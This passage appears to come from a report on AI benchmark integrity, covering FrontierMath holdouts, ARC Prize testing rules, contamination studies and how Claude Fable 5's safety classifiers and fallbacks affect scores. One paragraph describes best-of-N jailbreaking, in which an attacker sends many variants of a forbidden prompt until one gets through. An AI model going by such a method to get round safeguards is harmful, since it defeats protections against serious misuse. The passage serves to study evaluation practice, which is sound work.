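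Epoch has since withheld more of the benchmark. In 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also funded, and it now calls the original set Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the 2026 division of the private problems and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on each part. "Shared" here means that OpenAI has the solutions.

| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Score on shared problems | Score on withheld problems |
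|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, which is the pattern that contamination would produce. But only 53 problems are in the withheld part, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{237} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{53}} \approx 0.075,$$

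or 7.5 points. The gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. On Tier 4, where OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of 20 problems, the model did 30 points better on the withheld part. That is the opposite of what contamination would produce, though the numbers are small: 7 of 28 against 11 of 20. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were in the withheld part, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI's access made no difference, one would expect three or four.

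These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's models have memorised the solutions, but a holdout of this size could easily miss a modest advantage. It also could not detect the benefit if OpenAI used the shared problems to find training methods that improve mathematical ability generally, because scores would rise on both parts. The scores would then be accurate, but OpenAI would have had a development tool that its rivals lacked.

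Testing a closed model also exposes the holdout, because Epoch has to send OpenAI's endpoint even the 20 Tier 4 questions it otherwise withholds. Only Epoch's solutions stay private. A holdout is therefore most reliable for the first of a developer's models tested on it, since the developer may have had the questions in its logs for months by the time the next model is tested. Epoch has run Tier 4 on OpenAI's models well over a dozen times, including ten extra runs of GPT-5.4.

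OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Google also receive the problem statements whenever Epoch tests their closed models, although Romer complained that no other company would see the problems in advance. They do not receive the solutions, and they cannot openly use the problems for development as an owner can. Epoch avoided sending the statements to DeepSeek by running the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 through another host.

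### The released o3 scores about 10 per cent

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own results on 18 April (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025). The released model solved about 10 per cent of the problems (Gülen, 2025), compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had announced in December.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said publicly in December that o3 reached the higher figure of 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power while answering. Most people remembered that figure, although OpenAI's published results from December also included a lower one that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana pointed out.

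The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, that the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and manage its work). OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say how much each factor contributed.

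The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and the model failed the other 110, it would still score $45/290 \approx 15.5$ per cent. The rest of the difference presumably came from the model, the computing power or the scaffold. Epoch's settings may also have lowered scores somewhat. It later raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out.

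None of these explanations involves contamination, and the low score is weak evidence against it. If o3 had memorised the solutions during training, the released version would probably have retained many of them. But Epoch could not verify the December score directly, because OpenAI released a different version from the one that achieved it. As with Maverick on Arena, the public saw a score for a version it could not use, and in this case the developer had also run the test itself.

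### The conflict of interest

Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. Glazer had said that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal scores. Romer thought this was how an academic would reason, because being caught lying would end an academic's career. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, Romer argued, a false claim only has to last until the company has secured its lead. That gives OpenAI a motive to lie, which is a good reason not to rely on reputation alone but is not evidence that it lied. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Three months later, Epoch tested the released model and published a score far below OpenAI's.

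Epoch AI defends its agreement with OpenAI by arguing that the benchmark needed a funder and that industry sponsorship makes a benchmark more useful to the field. It approached several potential funders before it reached the agreement, and OpenAI provided technical expertise as well as money. Epoch also stresses that it is free to test any model, and its record supports this. Anthropic's Fable 5 led the rankings when Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch published a score of 2 per cent on Tier 4. API errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in that run. There is little sign that Epoch favoured its sponsor in the scoring, so the strongest objection to the FrontierMath deal is about secrecy and unequal access.

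*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025), a post accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues generally against relying on private evaluators with commercial ties. It focuses mainly on companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. Its example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while running a leaderboard that included their models. Such a company has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients. Even if it acts in good faith, its graders may prefer a style that they or their colleagues taught the client's model.

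To estimate this second effect, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the staff of two data companies. Each stand-in wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both stand-ins then judged the two trained models on 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7 per cent of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1 per cent of the time. In a simulated Elo ranking, changing the judge shifted each model's rating by 44 points.

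The experiment shows that the choice of judge can matter a lot when scores depend on taste. It doesn't show which judge was biased, because there was no neutral one. Language models also may not behave like human graders. FrontierMath largely avoids this problem because a program checks each answer, but the financial argument applies to it more directly. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate their evaluation staff from their commercial staff, as financial firms do. Such a statement in November 2024 would have prevented much of the anger at Epoch, though OpenAI would still have had the solutions.

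### Ownership and disclosure in 2026

Epoch now discloses much more. Its FrontierMath pages state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and they link to a conflict-of-interest statement. In *Funders*, Epoch commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and states that Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It gives amounts for most large donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but none for the contracts with developers. Readers can therefore see that most of Epoch's funding comes from donors, as Epoch says, but not how much it would lose if OpenAI stopped being a client.

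Secrecy has also made mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. An earlier error, in the statement of a public problem, provided an accidental check on memorisation. Several models gave the correct answer to the problem as printed, which did not match Epoch's answer. They had evidently worked out their answer rather than recalled Epoch's, although a single public problem is weak evidence about the private ones.

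OpenAI still advertises its FrontierMath results, and reported 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the same announcement fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent within hours and later rose to 83. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so the first change is a difference of only four problems, which a different run or setting could produce. Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41. If OpenAI reported on the full private set, Astra missed at most one of the problems that Epoch withholds, so access to the other solutions can't account for the result.

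Epoch launched its newest collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in July 2026 under a different ownership arrangement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this collection. Its problems are ones that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are no solutions to leak. A verifier program checks whether a proposed answer works, and Epoch retires each problem once an AI system solves it.

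To help pay mathematicians, Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone who wants it. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. A developer with a verifier can privately check thousands of attempts and train its models on the results, which is harder for a rival without one. But any answer it finds this way still solves an open problem, and its competitors can buy the same access.

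## ARC Prize: limiting how much of a hidden test developers see

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop in 2024, also takes money from AI companies, but says it gives sponsors no privileged access to its hidden tests. Like Epoch, it has to send questions to the developers of closed models. Its rules are meant to limit what developers can learn from those questions, and to reveal when those limits have failed.

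The foundation's benchmarks, the ARC-AGI series, are puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Every puzzle follows its own rule because the benchmarks measure how well a model copes with something new, and they can't measure that if the model has already seen the puzzles.

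### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize publishes some tasks for anyone to practise on. It ranks commercial models on a semi-private set, which it does not publish but does send to developers' endpoints. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this set has 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games. A third, private set has another 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize restricts it to a few trusted parties and uses it to decide its annual competition.

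ARC Prize never tests closed models on the private set, because sending the tasks to an API endpoint even once would make the set semi-private. Competition entrants submit their whole system, and ARC Prize runs it on the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning systems of 2026 are all open source and work offline. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to hand over a model's weights before ARC Prize could test it in the same way.

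In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test. Test-takers remember little of the SAT, whereas a developer's logs can keep every question. The paper recommends keeping the questions private and making the test's design public. ARC Prize roughly follows this model, since its testing code is open source and it explains its procedures in detail.

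The separation makes results harder to compare. The best competition entry of 2026 scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on the semi-private one. These figures don't show which system is better, because the tasks are different and the competition limits computing power much more tightly. The separation also prevents anyone from checking whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do equally well on tasks that OpenAI has never received.

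### The testing policy

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider it tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading model, because of this requirement. ARC Prize concedes that some leakage is possible over time even with these agreements, so it also plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year and base the ranking on fresh tasks.

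A benchmark can stop separating the best models in less than a year, well before its replacement arrives. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the benchmark launched, though that does not imply a leak.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, which saves money but leaves more random variation in the result. Using single runs also reduces exposure of the test, but only partly, because ARC Prize often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve results for that model, at six levels of effort in two test setups. OpenAI's servers could therefore have received material from the semi-private games in twelve runs.

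The policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded this, costing between $17,332 and $49,791. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows that ARC Prize had already exceeded the cap with that model and announced that it would set a hard maximum for each game. In the same thread, ARC Prize announced a new system prompt and decided not to retest six earlier models because that would cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

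A commercial API qualifies for the verified leaderboard only if its provider has gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize argues that commercial pressure to make generally capable models discourages such companies from overfitting to a benchmark. The argument is somewhat persuasive as a reason to exclude start-ups that need one impressive score to raise money. It is weaker as a reason to trust large companies, which can train for a benchmark as one skill among thousands without annoying their customers. Meta's revenue was well above the threshold when it entered a specially customised Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. The rule also keeps small labs off the verified leaderboard, although they can post unverified results on a community one.

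Several of the rules concern money. ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs towards ARC-AGI-3 and said the money would not affect testing. It names all its donors, discloses the API credits it accepts from labs, and does not allow sponsors to delay a result. Staff and board members must declare shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at a lab, and withdraw from decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. Withdrawal can address a conflict such as one person's shares in Google, but not the foundation's own interest in keeping its donors, because everyone who works there shares that interest.

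An academic panel provides some outside oversight. It started with four members, and the current policy names three: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. ARC Prize first announced that the panel would audit the verification process. It now describes the panel's work as a high-level review of the policy and approach, which is useful but much less than an audit, and says the panel does not check each result.

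In its policy, ARC Prize also tells developers not to treat the tests as a development tool, which is a sensible response to the kind of private testing that Meta did on Arena. But the policy doesn't limit how many versions a developer may submit. ARC Prize must publish a score within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public. The policy sets no deadline for versions that the developer never releases.

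### The gap between public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so models should tend to do better on those. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, or developers may have overfitted to them.

The policy gives no threshold for this alarm, but it does give tolerances for a related check on open-source submissions. ARC Prize accepts their scores only if the two results are close enough. These tolerances are the best available guide to the differences it considers normal.

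| Version | Expected difference | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---:|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public score higher | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Scores about equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private score higher | 15 points |

The tolerance for ARC-AGI-2 is too tight for the number of tasks. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving any task, and takes two independent sets of 120. The standard error of the difference between its scores is

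$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{120} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{120}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. An honest model would land outside the 3-point tolerance nearly two times in three. For a model that solves 95 per cent of tasks, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, and the false alarm rate is still more than a quarter. ARC Prize has calibrated the two sets to similar difficulty, which should reduce the variation somewhat, though probably not enough to make a 3-point difference surprising.

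With a wider tolerance of two standard errors, or 13 points, the check would rarely flag a model that had not seen leaked tasks, but it would also miss real leaks. A model that solves half of the tasks it has never seen and all of those that have leaked would gain 13 points on the semi-private set only if about 31 of the 120 tasks had leaked. A leak of ten tasks would add about 4 points, which is easy to mistake for luck.

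Following the gap across many models, as ARC Prize does, works better than judging a single model. If the semi-private tasks are slightly harder, they are harder for every model, and that constant difference does not affect the trend. The trend would be more informative if ARC Prize also ran open-weight models on its own machines, because the developers of those models would never have received the tasks. Its policy, however, implies that it turns to another provider for an open model only when the model's creator does not offer an API.

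The meaning of a change in the gap also depends on the benchmark version. On ARC-AGI-1, a leak of semi-private tasks would narrow the gap between the two scores, as the policy describes, but a submission that benefited from the leak would then pass more easily. On ARC-AGI-3, where the semi-private games are easier than the public ones, the same kind of leak would widen the gap. A narrower gap there would more likely mean that developers had overfitted to the public games.

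Some leaks would not widen the gap between public and semi-private scores. If a developer trained equally on public tasks and logged semi-private ones, both scores would rise together. High scores also leave little room for a gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries with exactly 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and a model at that level can score at most 1.5 points higher on the public tasks, whether or not anything has leaked.

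The gap also doesn't reveal training on the general style of the puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3, they gave it grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colours, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. They conclude that ARC data was well represented in its training, but could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or how much it helped. The model could have learned the colours from the public tasks alone, so this is not evidence that semi-private tasks leaked.

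The Decoder raised a similar possibility about Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored a then-record 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing any hidden game. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. This is consistent with targeted training, but two puzzle benchmarks can also disagree because they test different things.

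### How much exposure matters

Researchers have sent developers a great deal of benchmark data, often without thinking about it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. These papers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, some with the correct answers.

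The total is approximate. Where a paper did not mention sampling, the researchers assumed it used the whole dataset, which may overstate the exposure. Where several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the largest use, which may understate it. They also excluded data sent through the API, because OpenAI had promised not to train on it. The total therefore measures how much data OpenAI was free to train on, and does not show that it trained on any. ARC Prize's tests go through the API under stricter terms, so this history is mainly a warning about careless evaluators.

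Balloccu and colleagues also explain why questions can be valuable without their answers. They cite earlier research in which fine-tuning a model on instructions and text from the relevant field improved its performance, even though the training data lacked the correct labels. An ARC task contains worked examples by design, and a strong model could often supply the missing answer itself.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how contamination raises scores when a model has to write out its answer. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with full solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores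 jumped almost to the maximum.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero at every level of contamination. For models trained on 1,000 copies, scores also fell by a factor of about 40 when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Training for longer on fresh text also reduced the effect of contamination.

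These results suggest that one accidental copy of a test in a huge training set will probably not raise a score much. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of all the training text, a share that no benchmark would reach by accident in a leading model's training. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies, and even their largest was tiny by commercial standards. A single copy made the correct solutions measurably more probable, although it did not produce more correct answers. Later training stages also use much less data than the first, so a leaked question would make up a larger share of that data.

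As in the rewording experiment, ARC Prize could alter some semi-private tasks, by recolouring or rotating the grids, and see whether scores fall. The puzzles would remain equally hard for anyone who works them out. This would catch exact memorisation better than the public gap does, because it would compare scores on two versions of the same task. A developer could defeat the check by training on recoloured and rotated copies, but that would be hard to do by accident.

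### Leakage without any leaked questions

Developers also learn what kinds of ability a hidden test rewards. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. In this game, society cares about a large set of tasks, and the evaluator knows only some of them. A "task" is any way of measuring performance, including a whole benchmark. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer's best strategy is to train for that set and neglect everything else.

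If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a hidden collection, the developer has to prepare for any task it thinks might come up. A developer with a broad and accurate idea of what matters to society will then train a broadly capable model. The evaluator benefits from the developer's knowledge of tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

The benefit wears off with repetition. Suppose the developer learns which $k$ tasks the evaluator used in each round. Truong and colleagues prove that, after $t$ rounds, the loss to society from the developer's specialisation is at most

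$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + |F|},$$

where $B$ is the largest difference in score that any task can show between two models, and $|F|$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and 8 used per round, the bound reaches a sixth of its maximum after 10 rounds and half after 50. Using fewer tasks slows this down, but makes each score noisier. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

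Zero data retention does not prevent this kind of leakage, because the developer only needs to know what sort of task the evaluator favours, and ARC Prize publishes examples. Replacing old puzzles with new ones of the same kind would not help either. In the paper's model, the evaluator recovers by finding abilities it has neglected and shifting the test towards them. When the evaluator did this in simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the loss rose at first and later declined. By this reasoning, ARC Prize gained more from moving to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 than it would have from another batch of grid puzzles.

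The model assumes that the developer rationally pursues the score and that the evaluator can discover its own blind spots. The second assumption is harder to meet. The model also treats all specialisation as a loss to society. ARC Prize might disagree, since it wants developers to work on the abilities its puzzles test.

### The same model under different conditions

Even if no questions leak, a score depends on test conditions that the evaluator often has to negotiate with the developer. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It reported scores of 75.7 per cent within its cost limit and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium.

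As with o3's FrontierMath score, the earlier result came from a version that customers could not use. OpenAI had trained that preview on part of the public training set, which the rules allow, and the released version used less computing power. ARC Prize disclosed the preview's cost and computing power in December and later published the released version's lower scores. By then, the first announcement had shaped opinion of o3 for four months, which no rule about hidden questions could have prevented.

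The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 concerned the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent this way because, as The Decoder explained, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a setup that kept the reasoning between steps and summarised older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

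By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from a second harness, the provider adapter, which uses the features OpenAI had asked for. The two harnesses produced very different results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 figures date from November 2026. The lower one comes from ARC Prize's results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest effort setting, "none", which was 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

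Customers can use the features in the adapter, so a test without them may underrate the product. The standard harness, however, is better for comparing models from different companies, and it lets ARC Prize read everything the model carries forward. With the adapter, the model relies on saved reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so ARC Prize has less evidence of how the model got its higher score.

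The choice can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a standard-harness score of 79 per cent, almost 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's. ARC Prize's overview puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead, by 100 per cent to 97.72 per cent, presumably because both figures come from adapters.

ARC Prize's policy promises to label the harness for each result, but readers easily miss the distinction. The same overview lists GPT-6.2's 100 per cent and GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent in a single column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that its own launch coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's adapter score with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard one. That comparison suggests a rise of 92 points between the two models, but the rise on the standard harness was 55 points, which is still remarkable.

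Testing time also depends partly on the developer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the testing window was so short that ARC Prize could run ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort. However, ARC Prize publishes such omissions and has committed in its policy to explaining them.

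## Claude Fable 5: retained prompts and answers from a different model

ARC Prize could not test Claude Fable 5 under its data retention rule when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had decided to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. It had also added classifiers that stopped Fable 5 from answering certain questions. Evaluators who accepted Anthropic's 30-day retention therefore received some refusals and some answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had to decide how to score them.

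Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that Mythos 5 could give attackers serious help, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and that Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and a few other safety testers had access to Mythos 5, but benchmark makers generally did not, so they had no unrestricted version to compare Fable 5 with.

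### The 30-day retention rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to "Mythos-class models" on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Most API customers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data for 30 days. But customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on for part of their account before using Fable 5. OpenAI has a similar default but lets approved customers opt out, an exemption Anthropic did not offer at first.

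Anthropic's main reason for retaining prompts is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI gives the same reason for monitoring traffic. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that look harmless individually. The trade publication VKTR reported that Anthropic also wanted the data to reduce false positives in its safeguards.

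Anthropic promised to use the retained data only for safety and not to train models on it. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when automated systems flag possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

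These limits are fairly strict, but the exceptions matter for evaluators. Questions about hacking or dangerous biology are the most likely to set off the automated systems, so Anthropic may keep them for longer than 30 days and a person may read them. An evaluator that repeats a hacking test several times could look a little like someone attempting a best-of-N jailbreak. Evaluators have little means of checking that Anthropic keeps its word, as with OpenAI's promise not to train on API data. Eligible customers can get logs showing when someone accessed their data, which would provide some evidence. If a customer uses Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with that company, but it is still outside the evaluator's control.

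Epoch AI did test Fable 5 on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4, but does not mention the data terms. Under the standard terms, Anthropic would have kept the problem statements for at least 30 days. Epoch risked somewhat less than ARC Prize because Epoch's solutions would have stayed private, while ARC Prize's puzzles include worked examples.

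### Refusals and fallback

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs). If a classifier flagged one of these requests, the result depended on how the user had accessed the model. A fourth category, the development of leading AI models, initially worked differently.

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the app told the user. Through the API, which most evaluators used, Anthropic blocked the request and returned a reason. API customers could retry the question on another model or ask Anthropic's servers to do so automatically, in which case the response recorded the switch. Some other Claude products always switched to Opus and reported the switch as a separate event.

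Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's early data, at least 95 per cent of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable. The company acknowledged that it would block some harmless requests at first. In its system card, it explained that it had prioritised the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would make them more precise later.

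The 95 per cent figure describes ordinary use, and benchmarks contain many more science and security questions. In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has models complete tasks at a computer's command line, 20.9 per cent of attempts triggered a fallback. Anthropic did not report a separate Fable score on ProgramBench, because its classifiers block the benchmark's central task, reconstructing a program from its compiled form.

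### Scoring the refused questions

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares commercial models, tested Fable 5 before its release and counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's. It recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and ranked Fable 5 first with a score of 64.9.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Vals, another evaluation company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals published a second set of scores in which every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index score only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank from second to 94th.

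A simple formula shows how the two scores are related. Let $f$ be the fraction of questions that the classifiers divert to Opus, $a$ the fraction of the remaining questions that Fable answers correctly, and $b$ the fraction of the diverted questions that Opus answers correctly. The blended score is

$$S = (1-f)a + fb.$$

If refusals count as failures, the second term is zero and the score is $(1-f)a$. Vals AI's two GPQA scores therefore differ by $fb$, the 37.62 percentage points that Opus contributed.

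If the two scores come from the same run, they also imply that Fable 5 refused about two in five of the questions. Since $b$ cannot be more than 1, $f$ must be at least 37.6 per cent. Since $a$ cannot be more than 1, $1-f$ must be at least 55.56 per cent, so $f$ is at most 44.4 per cent. These limits on $f$ also give a range for the score Fable would have received if Vals had left out the refused questions.

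| Treatment of a refused question | Formula | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---:|
| Count Opus 4.8's answer | $(1-f)a + fb$ | 93.18% |
| Count a failure | $(1-f)a$ | 55.56% |
| Leave the question out | $a$ | 89–100% |

The first score describes the service a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the second describes the API without a fallback, which was the default. Someone who wants to know how good the model itself is at science might prefer the third, but the classifiers did not pick the refused questions at random. They probably removed many biology and chemistry questions, so the third score may mostly reflect physics. Anthropic's system card gives no GPQA score for Fable 5 to compare against, only one of 94.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

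On other benchmarks, the fallback made less difference. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. Opus had answered 9 per cent of the questions in Fable's place. If it got about 45 per cent of those right, roughly its score on the whole test, it added about 4 points to Fable's score, and Fable would still have come first with its refusals counted as failures.

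### Comparisons without the refused tasks

An evaluator that leaves out refused tasks needs to compare the other models on the same remaining tasks, as Agents' Last Exam did. UC Berkeley's RDI centre is one of the leaders of this test of long professional tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which helped to fund it. Agents' Last Exam ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, where the classifiers sometimes switched models in the middle of a task. It separated the tasks that Fable completed alone from those in which Opus took part. On the tasks Fable completed alone, it passed 22.8 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. This is better evidence of Fable's own ability than a blended score, at least for the kinds of task that its classifiers allow.

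Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, also left refusals out, and a small number of them could have changed its ranking. On 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Fable refused another 26 tasks that Opus completed. If those refusals counted as zeros, Fable's average would fall to 90.3, and Opus would score higher overall if it averaged at least 32 out of 100 on those tasks. Tessl disclosed the exclusion and did not present the 0.9-point difference as meaningful.

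### Predicting a blended score

It is tempting to estimate a blended score from the two models' published averages. Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 offer a rare opportunity to check this, because they include the unrestricted model. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7, and the fallback rate was 20.9 per cent. The formula predicts

$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

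per cent for Fable 5. It actually scored 84.3.

Chance could explain the difference of 2.6 points. Each model made 445 attempts, and the standard error of the comparison is about 2 points even if the attempts were independent. The score may also be lower because the flagged tasks were harder than average, or because Opus had to continue from where Fable stopped, which may be harder than starting from the beginning. If Fable solved 88 per cent of the attempts it completed alone, Opus solved about 70 per cent of the ones it took over.

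An evaluator therefore can't replace $a$ and $b$ with the models' overall averages and expect an accurate answer. It has to record which model handled each task, then publish the fallback rate and each model's result separately.

### Weakened answers without notice

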